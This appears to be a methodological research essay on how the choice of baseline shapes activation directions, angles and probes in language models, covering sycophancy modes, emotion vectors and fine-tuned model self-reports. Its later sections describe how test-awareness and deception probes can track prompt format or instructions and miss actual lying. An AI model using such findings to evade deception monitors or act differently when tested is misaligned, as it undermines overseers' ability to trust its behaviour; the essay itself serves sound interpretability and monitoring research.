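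The components also depend on whether the researcher subtracts the mean before finding them. Standard PCA does this and describes the variation around the mean. Without that step, the first component mostly follows the mean itself. For the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), the first component is (0, 1) with the mean removed and (1, 0) with it left in. Kuli left it in, on the grounds that there were only four vectors.

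Jain and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the mean, but their interpretation depends on it. They describe the best-aligned directions as all three modes pushing the activation the same way from the baseline, which makes sense only if they kept the mean. But one of their experiments suggests they subtracted it. They added flattery's mean deviation to neutral runs, keeping only the part along flattery's first few components. One component recovered 36% of the behavioural shift and eight recovered 98%. If they had kept the mean, the first component would probably have pointed in almost the same direction as the mean deviation, and the other seven would have added little.

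With the mean removed, a shared baseline makes the modes look alike in another way. What remains of the deviation vector for situation *i* under mode *k* is

g(i, k) − g(i, b)

where *g* is the interaction between situation and persona. The second term is the neutral persona's own interaction with the situation, and it is identical for all three modes.

Suppose this term varies along one direction with a variance of 4, and each mode's own interaction varies along a separate direction with a variance of 1, with all these directions perpendicular. PCA on any mode's deviation vectors then returns the neutral persona's direction first, with 80% of the variance, and the mode's own direction second. With two components per mode, the principal angles between any two modes are 0 and 90 degrees. The result is a shared axis with most of the variance and a tail specific to each mode, much like the structure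 that Jain and colleagues report. Yet the shared axis comes entirely from the neutral persona, and the modes themselves have nothing in common.

Two modes can have small principal angles between them and still be easy to tell apart, because two clouds of points can vary in the same directions around different centres. Warm accommodation and conflict avoidance shared 17 of 50 dimensions at layer 18 and 37 at layer 34 (a figure caption in the study gives the later overlap as 100%), but the probes still separated them without error at layer 34.

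### Which mode is nearest to the baseline

In deviation space, every baseline activation is at zero, so the distance from the baseline to a deviation vector is the vector's length. The mode nearest to the baseline in a given situation is therefore the one whose persona prompt changed the activation least.

Collapsing a condition to a point also makes it trivial to classify. When Jain and colleagues removed the top ten deviation directions at layer 18, a probe still classified every baseline case correctly, which they note is expected by construction. It correctly classified 40.5% of the warm cases, 31.0% of the conflict-avoidant ones and 29.0% of the flattering ones. These differences may only reflect which labels the probe assigned more often, though Jain and colleagues take them as a measure of how compactly the model encodes each mode. The three figures average 33.5%, almost exactly what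 guessing among three modes would give.

Conflict avoidance was the mode nearest the baseline in 84.7% of cases at layer 18 and 79.6% at layer 22. Jain and colleagues must have searched for neighbours among raw activations, or compared only runs of the same situation, because a search of the whole deviation space would have given all 948 baseline points the same nearest neighbour. Either way, the most natural explanation is that the conflict-avoidant prompt usually produces the smallest shift. They hint at this when they call the magnitude of its deviation "near-baseline".

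A count of nearest neighbours doesn't measure how much smaller the shift is. If the three modes moved every activation by 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, the first would be nearest to the baseline 100% of the time, even though its shift would be only 0.1 smaller than the next.

The study's other numbers narrow down the baseline's position a little. The raw distances determine the triangle formed by the three modes' averages, and the deviation cosines determine the angles between the lines from the baseline to the triangle's corners. If the averages are again equally long, only four baseline positions fit these numbers. In one, all three mean deviations are about 17% of an activation's length, so the baseline is almost equally far from all three modes. In another, the mean deviation is 7% for conflict avoidance, 14% for warm accommodation and 18% for flattery. The other two put the baseline nearest to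 warm accommodation or flattery, which would be hard to reconcile with the 84.7%.

Even the position with the 7% shift wouldn't show that conflict avoidance is the model's default posture. Jain and colleagues compare the 84.7% with a chance level of 33%, but that level is right only if the three persona prompts are equally forceful, which their design doesn't ensure. The comparison also includes only the three sycophantic modes, and the study's anti-sycophantic persona might have been nearer than any of them.

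### What to compare an angle with

An observed cosine is easier to interpret when compared with a floor, the value expected if two modes are unrelated, and a ceiling, the value expected if they are the same. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) bases its floor on random directions and counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds 2/√D in a space of D dimensions, or roughly 0.03 for its models. This floor is reasonable for that paper because its text and image vectors come from separate sets of examples, but it would be far too low for modes that share a baseline.

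Shuffling the labels gives a better floor. Within each situation, the researcher randomly reassigns the four condition labels, including the baseline, and recomputes the deviation cosines, repeating this many times. The four averages then differ only by chance. If those differences are spread over many directions, the averages are about equally far apart, so the cosines should be around 1/2. Jain and colleagues shuffled labels 2,000 times to test whether a probe could separate the modes in their 80 scenarios without persona prompts (it could, with p = 0.0005), but they didn't apply the method to the angles.

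A common ceiling is split-half agreement, the cosine between two versions of the same direction computed from separate halves of the data. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it when comparing two directions in Qwen3-8B, one for facts presented as retrieved memories and one for facts presented as ordinary context. For each direction, they averaged the activations for prompts with a true fact and with a false one, then subtracted the activations for a prompt with no fact. (They call this the null prompt, meaning a baseline rather than a statistical null hypothesis.) The two directions had a cosine of 0.736, well above a floor of zero but below the 0.942 agreement between two random halves of the memory data. The gap was much wider at layer 34, where the cosine between the presentations was 0.548 and the split-half agreement was 0.952.

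A direction estimated from half the data is noisier than one estimated from all of it, so split-half agreement is slightly below the ceiling. A standard correction replaces an agreement of *r* with 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which raises 0.942 to 0.97.

Ceilings can differ a lot even within one study. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, but the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations in two of the models scored between 0.45 and 0.84. A moderate cosine between text and image is therefore closer to the ceiling for those concepts than for the others.

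Comparing random halves of the data would probably add little for the average deviation vectors in the sycophancy study, because averaging over 474 situations removes nearly all the chance variation, so the ceiling on similarity would be close to 1. The comparison would be more useful for the 50-dimensional subspaces, whose minor directions are harder to estimate. If two halves of the flattery data shared only 20 of 50 dimensions, the 13 that flattery shares with warm accommodation would seem a large overlap.

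For the averages, it would be better to split by something that might matter, such as setting, with one direction computed from workplace scenes and the other from family scenes. Kuli did this with speakers, computing the two directions from different halves of its ten speakers. The similarity between anger in one half and anger in the other was 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. In these cases, changing both the emotion and the speakers made little more difference than changing the speakers alone. But sadness was much more similar to itself across the halves than to any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58.

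The cosines between different emotions were about a third lower than when both directions used all ten speakers. Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity, but the two halves no longer shared any neutral recordings, which would also lower the cosines. Although the directions were nearly identical, a probe on layer 24 distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy for speakers it hadn't been trained on, compared with 33% for guessing.

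The direction of a deviation vector can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Braun computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in distinct directions, although they steered about equally well overall. The angle between the vectors for two modes is therefore weak evidence that the modes are different behaviours, unless it is larger than the angle between vectors from two wordings of the same behaviour.

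The most direct check would use two neutral prompts. The sycophancy study could have added a second neutral persona, such as "a sensible person who speaks plainly", to its "thoughtful and balanced" one. The difference between the two sets of neutral activations would show how far, and in what direction, a change of wording alone moves the model. If this shift were as long as the one for conflict avoidance, the baseline-proximity finding would mean very little. If its cosines with the three modes were as high as their cosines with one another, the sycophancy axis would mostly be a direction away from one particular prompt.

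The two neutral prompts could also replace the shared baseline, with one subtracted from flattery and the other from conflict avoidance. This would lower the cosine from 1/2 to 0 in the example with right angles, but any similarity caused by what the two neutral prompts have in common would remain.

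## How the choice of baseline changes the direction

Moving the baseline from *b* to another activation *b′* adds the same vector to every deviation:

a − b′ = (a − b) + (b − b′)

How far a change of baseline turns a direction depends on *r*, the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the original deviation. If *r* is below 1, the direction can turn by at most arcsin(*r*), which is about 12 degrees for *r* = 0.2 and 30 degrees for *r* = 0.5. If *r* is above 1, the new direction can point anywhere.

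Changing the baseline can turn a short deviation vector more than a long one. At one of the baseline positions that fit the sycophancy study's published angles, the mean deviation is 7% of an activation's length for conflict avoidance and 18% for flattery. If rewording the neutral persona moved the baseline by 3.5% of an activation's length, the direction for conflict avoidance could turn by up to 30 degrees, and the direction for flattery by up to 11 degrees.

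### Six baselines

Researchers use at least six kinds of baseline, and each suits a different question. In the table, *i* is a situation, *k* is the mode of interest and K is the number of conditions.

| Baseline | Direction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | a(i, k) − a(i, neutral) | How does this persona change the activation compared with a bland one? |
| No instruction | a(i, k) − a(i, none) | How does it differ from the model's default? |
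| Opposite behaviour | a(i, k) − a(i, opposite) | What separates the two behaviours? |
| Mean over conditions | a(i, k) − (1/K) Σⱼ a(i, j) | What sets this condition apart from the others in the study? |
| Components of neutral text | *d* − UUᵀ*d* | What is left of a direction *d* outside the directions in which neutral texts vary? |
| Another model | a(i, trained model) − a(i, original model) | What did training change on this input? |

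The columns of U are principal components of activations from neutral text, and UUᵀ*d* is the part of *d* that lies along them.

An invented example shows how the first four can disagree. Suppose an activation has three entries, for praise, for candour and for how detailed a character the prompt describes. The averages are (6, 1, 4) for a flatterer, (0, 3, 1) for a neutral persona, (0, 2, 0) with no instruction and (−3, 5, 4) for a harsh critic whose description is as detailed as the flatterer's. The direction for flattery is then

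- (6, −2, 3) from the neutral persona
- (6, −1, 4) from no instruction
- (9, −4, 0) from the critic
- (5, −2, 1) from the mean of the three personas

The cosine between the second and third of these is 0.81. A baseline without a persona puts the whole effect of having a detailed character into the direction. In the sycophancy study, scenarios without persona prompts produced activations with a large constant offset from the others, which gives some reason to worry about this effect. If Jain and colleagues had used runs without a persona as their baseline, much of that offset would have gone into every deviation vector. This baseline also isn't neutral, because a chat model without instructions still has habits from its training.

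Using the critic as the baseline cancels the character description completely, which is the main argument for using an opposite. But a third of the 9 in the first entry comes from the critic's hostility, and we couldn't work out that share from the direction alone.

A baseline can contain the same subject matter as the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compared 168 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply describes a style in ordinary English and the other adopts it. The styles included foreign languages, output formats and personas. Because both replies concern the same style, the shared content should cancel and leave a direction for describing a style rather than adopting it.

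### A calm baseline that asks for honesty

A baseline's label can be misleading. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, four impossible coding tasks, such as summing any list in constant time without a loop. After its first attempt, the model received feedback in one of eight framings: calm, pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. Five random seeds for each combination of task and framing gave 160 conversations. For each framing, Usman averaged the activations at the last token of the replies, then subtracted the average for calm.

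At the last layer, the directions for approval and urgency had a cosine similarity of 0.957. The approval framing describes senior leadership watching a demo, and the urgency framing describes a system that is down while users suffer. Curiosity and urgency had a cosine similarity of −0.252. Usman calls them geometrically opposite, although the angle between them is only about 105 degrees.

Usman concedes that calm is itself a meaningful prompt, not a neutral one. It includes a statement that the constraint still can't be met honestly in the general case, followed by the instruction to "Revise with the most truthful, general, constraint-aware answer." Subtracting calm therefore subtracts a request for truthfulness. Of the other seven framings, two are similar in content, since encouragement includes advice to be honest and curiosity includes an acknowledgment that the task is impossible. When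 Usman sorted the seven directions into two clusters, these two formed one cluster and the remaining five formed the other.

This makes the study's main geometric finding harder to interpret. The first principal component of the seven directions accounted for 59.5% of their variance and had a cosine of 0.951 with an axis from positive framings (curiosity and encouragement) to negative ones (pressure, threat and shame). Usman interprets this component as something like a scale of emotional tone. But the positive framings are also the ones that allow the model to admit defeat, so the component could equally represent that permission.

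The behavioural scores have a related weakness. Calm had the most replies with honest language, 7 out of 20, but the scoring program searched for phrases such as "cannot" and "general case", which both appear in the calm prompt. A model could therefore have scored as honest just by repeating its instructions.

Distances between the framings don't depend on the baseline. The published vectors, measured from calm, have lengths of 41.0 for urgency, 39.2 for approval and 34.8 for curiosity. By the law of cosines, urgency is 11.9 from approval and 60.1 from curiosity. Approval and urgency are therefore close whatever the baseline, and their cosine is far above the 1/2 they would have from sharing a baseline if all the conditions were equally far apart. Angles do depend on the baseline. If it were urgency instead of calm, the cosine between calm and curiosity would be 0.83.

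The approval and urgency prompts both contain the words "right now" and "ship", though Usman considers their surface framing entirely different and so finds the closeness of their directions notable. Since the activations come from the ends of the replies, the two directions may be similar simply because the model wrote similar code.

### The mean over conditions

Jorgensen and colleagues used mean-centring in 2023 to remove the common vector. Researchers have since applied the idea to whole families of concepts, using each family's average as the baseline.

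A prominent example is the emotion vectors that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Generate short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with the same 100 topics for every emotion and 12 stories per combination (205,200 in all).
2. Average the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all stories for the same emotion.
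3. Subtract the mean over the 171 emotions.
4. Run PCA on activations from emotionally neutral dialogues, take the leading components that together explain 50% of the variance, and remove them from every emotion vector.

In symbols, where μ(e) is the average for emotion *e* and μ̄ is the mean of these averages,

v(e) = (I − UUᵀ)(μ(e) − μ̄)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Because every topic occurs equally often with every emotion, step 3 cancels the topics' additive effects, just as a matched baseline would. It would also cancel a neutral baseline. If we first subtracted some neutral activation *n* from every emotion's average, *n* would be in the mean as well and drop out:

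(μ(e) − n) − (μ̄ − n) = μ(e) − μ̄

Neutral text therefore enters the recipe only in step 4, through the directions in which neutral dialogues differ from one another.

These vectors are measured from the mean of a list of emotion words, so they depend on which words are on the list. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, before any training as an assistant. On the axis from unpleasant to pleasant, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side. Hollowell attributed the imbalance to the list, because human ratings of the emotions predicted even more on that side. Adding fifty synonyms for joy to the list would move the mean towards joy and shorten the existing joy vectors, with no change in the model.

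The bias from centring also depends on the number of conditions. For equidistant emotions, centring gives each pair of directions a cosine of −0.2 if there are six emotions but only −0.006 if there are 171, so the bias is negligible in a large set.

The choice of texts also affects the direction. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of emotion stories, then ran both models on both sets. They correlated the second principal component of the emotion vectors with human ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or calm an emotion is. With stories by Apertus, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. The emotion averages and the shared component subtracted from them are both computed from the same stories,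 so changing which model writes the stories changes both.

van der Ben and colleagues give a formula that applies step 4 directly to the raw averages, without step 3. Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean anyway, so this shouldn't affect their principal components. It would affect cosines between emotions, because whatever part of the common vector survived step 4 would still be in every vector.

### What removing neutral components does

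The effect of step 4 varies greatly between models. In Hollowell's replication, it removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors, and the vectors' agreement with human ratings improved slightly.

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a much larger effect in two Qwen2.5 models. For each of eight emotions, they subtracted the mean of the other seven, which gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of all eight but a vector 8/7 as long. They tested each direction by scoring new texts with it and measuring how well the scores picked out the right emotion (as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance). They also compared a sentiment direction, the average difference between positive and negative tweets, with the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

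| Model | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Correlation with human ratings of pleasantness | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AUC for detecting emotions | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AUC for detecting emotions | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine with the sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 |
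| Qwen2.5-3B | Cosine with the sentiment direction | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe on tweets | 88.66% | 87.99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe on tweets | 90.70% | 90.09% |

The large gains in Qwen probably come from removing a single direction. At the layers that Khan and colleagues selected for their sentiment tests, one component explained over 99% of the variance of neutral text in both models, so the 50% rule removed only that one. Removing such a component can turn a nearly useless contrast into a good detector while barely changing the contrast itself. Suppose neutral texts typically vary by 100 in the first entry and by 1 in the second, and the contrast for joy is (0.5, 2). A text's score is its dot product with this vector. Joy raises the score by 4.25, but ordinary variation in the first entry changes it by about 50. After we remove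 the first entry, joy raises the score by 4 and the ordinary variation is about 2.

The sentiment probe didn't need this correction. It takes all eight emotion scores as input, and if the same nuisance signal affects all of them to different degrees, training can find weights that cancel it. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the removed component also contained a little sentiment information.

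The improvement for Gemma is modest. Only 45 of the emotions had human ratings, and Hollowell's 95% interval for the pleasantness correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. When Hollowell applied the same cleaning procedure to the token embeddings, the arousal correlation fell from 0.282 to 0.179.

The cleaned vectors also had confounds. On ordinary text, at least 52% of them responded most strongly at a token with no conceptual content of its own. These responses could still be legitimate, since models seem to collect information about a passage at punctuation marks.

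Neutral dialogues differ in how polite and warm they are, and this variation can distort behavioural directions. If warmth were one of the dialogues' leading components, step 4 would remove part of what distinguishes warm accommodation from the other modes.

### When the neutral activations already carry the behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński wanted to get fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, each trained further on a smaller dataset, to describe in plain English what they had learned. For each version, they computed a behaviour direction by subtracting its average activation on generic prompts from its average activation on its training prompts. They then trained a small add-on that pushed the model's activations towards this direction while the model answered questions about itself.

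One of the models had learned to answer requests like "Name a place related to the number 91" with a former German city, such as Danzig. Nothing in the training data was nationalist, but the model began bringing up German nationalism and Nazi-era history in other conversations. It seemed somewhat German even on generic prompts, so using those prompts as the baseline could subtract part of the direction we want to find.

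Write T for the average activation of the fine-tuned model and O for that of the original one, with P for the training prompts and N for the neutral ones. The usual direction is T(P) − T(N). Adding and subtracting O(P) and O(N) splits it into three parts:

T(P) − T(N) = [T(P) − O(P)] − [T(N) − O(N)] + [O(P) − O(N)]

The first bracket is what fine-tuning changed on the training prompts, and the second is what it changed on neutral prompts. The third is how the original model already distinguished the two kinds of prompt. If the behaviour has spread to neutral prompts, the second bracket contains some of it, and the minus sign takes it away. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoided this by using the original model for the neutral part:

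T(P) − O(N) = [T(P) − O(P)] + [O(P) − O(N)]

Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the topic of number puzzles and the second represents Germanness. Let O(N) = (0, 0), O(P) = (5, 0), T(N) = (0, 2) and T(P) = (5, 3). The usual direction, T(P) − T(N), is (5, 1), which is mostly about puzzles. Using the original model's neutral activations as the baseline instead gives T(P) − O(N) = (5, 3), which keeps the 2 units of Germanness that subtracting T(N) removes.

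Kutsyk and Zieliński checked in two ways whether the real T(N) − O(N) contained anything German, first using the logit lens to translate it into words at layer 32. Of the 100 tokens the vector promoted most, 12 were on a list of German-related terms, including "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH". They repeated this for a model trained to slip poison into fish recipes and another trained to give false answers, using lists suited to those behaviours, and found no matches. Because the German list included general words such as "Hallo" and "GmbH", the matches show that the vector is about Germany or the German language, but not that it is about nationalism.

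The second check was to add half of this vector at every layer while the model answered 12 questions about itself. The share of questions on which it named its behaviour rose by 0.25 (three questions), and its answers now mentioned the German Reich. The same procedure lowered the share by 0.58 for the poison model and 0.08 for the false-answer model. With 12 questions, a change of 0.25 is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the first check.

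With the repaired direction, the German-cities model named its behaviour in at least one of five tries on 13 of 100 standard questions. It was still the hardest case in the study. The two checks explain why the usual baseline loses signal for this model, but they don't measure how much the replacement baseline raised the number of questions on which it succeeded.

The repaired direction also keeps the puzzle component of 5, because number prompts and generic prompts differ in topic under either model. Running both models on the same training prompts would remove that component, giving T(P) − O(P) = (0, 3). This is a matched baseline, with fine-tuning replacing the persona. Kutsyk and Zieliński also computed this difference, but used it only to confirm that the logit lens could find a behaviour where one was present.

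Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if the same entries mean roughly the same thing in both. That is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version, but it fails for models trained separately, even when their vectors have the same number of entries. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the emotion recipe to several models that read both text and images. Vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, which both have 4,096 dimensions, had a cosine near zero. Fitting a rotation between the models on unrelated photographs raised the cosines for emotions in faces to between 0.40 and 0.55. A researcher would need such a conversion before subtracting, and most of the difference could still be conversion error.

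The neutral persona in the sycophancy study may have a mild version of the German-cities problem. GPT-4o-mini rated the neutral persona's replies as clearly more sycophantic than those of the anti-sycophantic persona. If the neutral activations already contain some sycophancy, subtracting them shrinks the sycophantic part of every deviation vector, so the parts due to prompt length and wording make up more of it.

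### A behaviour as an offset from an origin

So far the baseline has served to find a direction. It is also needed to measure where an activation lies along one. Suppose that activations follow the model

a = o + t*d* + (everything else)

where *d* is a direction of length 1, *t* is the strength of the behaviour, *o* is the origin, and everything else is at right angles to *d*. The strength is then (a − o) · *d*. The dot product a · *d* on its own also includes o · *d*, which can be large because *o* contains the common vector.

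For example, let neutral runs have a dot product of 8 with *d*, and flattering runs 13. With the neutral runs as origin, the flattering runs have strength 5. If someone removes the component along *d* completely, as in the simplest kind of ablation, the dot product becomes 0 and the strength −8. That is further from neutral than flattery was, in the opposite direction. To remove only the flattery, one has to return the dot product to 8:

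a′ = a − [(a − o) · *d*] *d*

The runs that define zero can be chosen separately from the direction. If the model flatters a little by default and its runs without instructions have a dot product of 10, then relative to those runs the flattering persona has strength 3 and the neutral persona has strength −2. The choice of zero doesn't change the direction, but it determines whether the neutral persona counts as neutral or mildly blunt.

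Cosines with a direction also depend on the origin. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained their add-on until activations reached a cosine of 0.2 with the behaviour direction, and they subtracted an average activation first. If an activation has a common entry of 100 and a behaviour entry of 5, its cosine with the behaviour direction is 0.05 without centring. The behaviour entry would have to be about 20 for the cosine to reach 0.2. Centring removes the 100, which raises the cosine to 1.

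### Testing baseline sensitivity

There is no baseline that is right for every question, but a researcher can measure how much the choice matters:

1. Write about five neutral personas that differ in wording. Give them the same length and level of detail as the mode prompts, and check each for requests, such as a call for honesty, that the modes lack.
2. Run the situations under each neutral persona and once with no persona, recording the same layer and token. For all 948 situations in the sycophancy study this would take 5,688 extra prompts, but the model only has to read them, and a random 200 situations would need just 1,200.
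3. For each mode, compute the mean deviation from each neutral persona, from the no-persona runs and from the grand mean over all the personas. Count the neutral paraphrases as a single condition in the grand mean, or they will pull it towards themselves.
4. Report the cosines between these versions of the same mode's direction, the lowest as well as the average, next to the agreement between random halves of the data. Also report how far each change moved the baseline as a fraction of the mode's deviation.
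5. Repeat any result that depends on the origin, such as the angles between modes or which mode is nearest to neutral, with each baseline.

Two versions of the flattery direction compared in step 4 both contain the average activation for flattery. This raises their cosine, just as a shared baseline does, so a cosine of 0.6 between paraphrases would be poor agreement.

If five paraphrases of a neutral persona give nearly the same direction but runs with no persona give a different one, the direction is stable but includes the effect of having a persona at all, and the researcher can report both versions. If the paraphrases disagree, each direction is specific to the pair of prompts that produced it. Averaging the five baselines would then shrink the effects peculiar to each wording, to about 45% of their size if those effects are unrelated, but it wouldn't reduce any effect that all five wordings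 share.

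## Telling a representation of behaviour from a trace of the prompt

Rewording the persona for a mode can change a deviation vector, just as rewording the neutral persona can. Because Jain and colleagues used only one prompt per mode, their deviation vector for flattery contains the effects of that prompt's vocabulary, length, tone and subject matter as well as the effect of the behaviour itself. We can't separate these effects using the vector alone.

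*AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automates the writing of contrasting prompts, lists the usual unwanted differences between them as length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. Unwanted differences are easy to introduce by accident. An example pair for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went, so the requests differ in medium and audience as well as formality.

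A direction built by contrasting prompts may not affect the behaviour it was built for. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) built directions for 67 behaviours in each of three models, and between 15 and 20 per model did not reliably shift their target behaviour.

### Counting prompts instead of situations

Suppose several prompts describe the same mode. The effect of prompt *p* for mode *k* then has two parts:

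c(k, p) = behaviour(k) + wording(p)

With only one prompt per mode, the representation of the behaviour and the trace of the prompt always occur together, so more data from the same prompt cannot separate them. Adding situations reduces only the noise that comes from situations.

To put invented numbers on this, let the behaviour move the activation by 4 and the wording of each prompt move it by 3 in a direction of its own. Let each situation add noise of size 10 to the deviation. Averaging over 948 situations reduces the noise to 10/√948, or about 0.3, but the mode prompt and the baseline prompt each still contribute 3. The cosine between the average deviation and the true behaviour direction is

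4 / √(4² + 3² + 3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.68

If we divide the same 948 situations among ten pairs of prompts, the noise stays the same but the squared wording effect falls from 18 to 1.8. This raises the cosine to 0.95 without any extra runs. Like averaging over several baselines, it doesn't remove effects common to all the prompts, such as the effect of greater length.

Biologists call the underlying mistake pseudoreplication. An example is treating a thousand measurements of one fertilised plant as if they came from a thousand plants. In the sycophancy study, the treatment is the persona prompt, so there is one independent example of each mode.

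The number of prompts per condition also limits how small a p-value a significance test can give, regardless of the number of situations. To test whether flattering prompts differ from neutral ones by more than arbitrary groups would, a researcher can split the prompts into two equal groups in every possible way and count how often the separation is at least as large as the real one. With one prompt per condition, there is only one possible split, so the p-value is 1. With three prompts per condition, there are ten splits and the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Four prompts allow 35 splits (0.03), and five allow 126 (0.008).

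Probes also need to be tested on prompts they weren't trained on, for instance by training on four descriptions of a flatterer and testing on a fifth. Training sets can be much larger than this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts to train deception probes. Sixteen pairs cover types of deception from white lies to forgery, seven are controls for behaviours that aren't deceptive, and 34 vary only how the prompt frames the distinction between honesty and dishonesty, for instance as an identity or as a role.

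Using more prompts won't help isolate a behaviour if they all induce the same extra behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictitious characters with two traits each. One character explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. The researchers then wrote three system prompts that asked only for the rubber-duck style. On questions that probed for the second trait, the trained model discouraged friendships in 45% of its replies on average, compared with none for a model that hadn't seen the documents. In the trained model, a deviation vector for the rubber-duck style would probably include some discouragement of friendship, however the researcher worded the prompt.

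### Probes that followed format or instructions

Studies of test awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, provide a clear case of a probe that learned the format of the prompts instead. These studies often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real user chats, but benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, and chats don't. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effect of format from that of being a test in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model rewrote user chats as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-comprehension dataset, served as tests in a casual format. The table gives the percentage of each set that a probe at layer 24 classified as tests.

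| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual tests | User chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe classified text by its layout. Length and tone can't explain its errors, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets (the medians were 248 and 113 characters before matching), and rewriting the chats in academic prose without changing their layout had almost no effect. This control at first hid some of the errors, because the rewriting model had filled in answers to some of the questions. Removing those answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

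*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that the second probe recovers a genuine signal of context, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Its training data included examples from all four sets, so it could have learned to recognise lines from MuTual. When Devbunova applied it to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests written for testing models, it classified none of them as tests.

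Probes for deception can detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models of four sizes 1,000 factual questions, with a system prompt that requested either honest or deliberately false answers. Probes at the last token of the reply separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" runs, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes performed about as well on these runs as on those with false answers, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

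Kumar concludes that the probe detects "the deceptive prompt regime", but says the result is also consistent with an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. Either way, the score doesn't show whether the model lied. When Kumar tested these probes on another dataset, in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief, the AUC ranged from 0.15 to 0.75 across the four models. An AUC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

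The probes also failed on replies in unfamiliar styles. Adding pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the training data restored an average AUC of about 0.98 on four other styles, including slang and sarcasm. This rules out style as the explanation, and Kumar takes it as evidence of a deception signal. But the honest and deceptive runs have different instructions in every style, so the probes could still be detecting the instructions.

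### Eighty scenarios without a persona prompt

Jain and colleagues wrote their 80 scenarios without persona prompts to check whether the probes were only reading those prompts. Each scenario was a single user message. There were 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones, and each group relied on a different kind of situation:

- For warm accommodation, a vulnerable and emotionally invested person wants reassurance.
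- For flattery, there is a chance of recognition, promotion or belonging.
- For conflict avoidance, someone hostile threatens anger, retaliation or open confrontation.
- In the neutral scenarios, a low-stakes factual exchange makes honesty cost nothing.

They first trained fresh probes on these scenarios alone, using cross-validation (repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest). They then applied probes trained on the original persona prompts to the new scenarios, with and without standardising each set to remove the offset between them. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

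| Layer | Fresh probe, three modes | Transfer, raw | Transfer, standardised | Transfer, standardised, with neutral as a fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 96.7 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 38.8 |
| 18 | 96.7 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| 22 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 81.7 | 50.0 |
| 26 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 32.5 |
| 34 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

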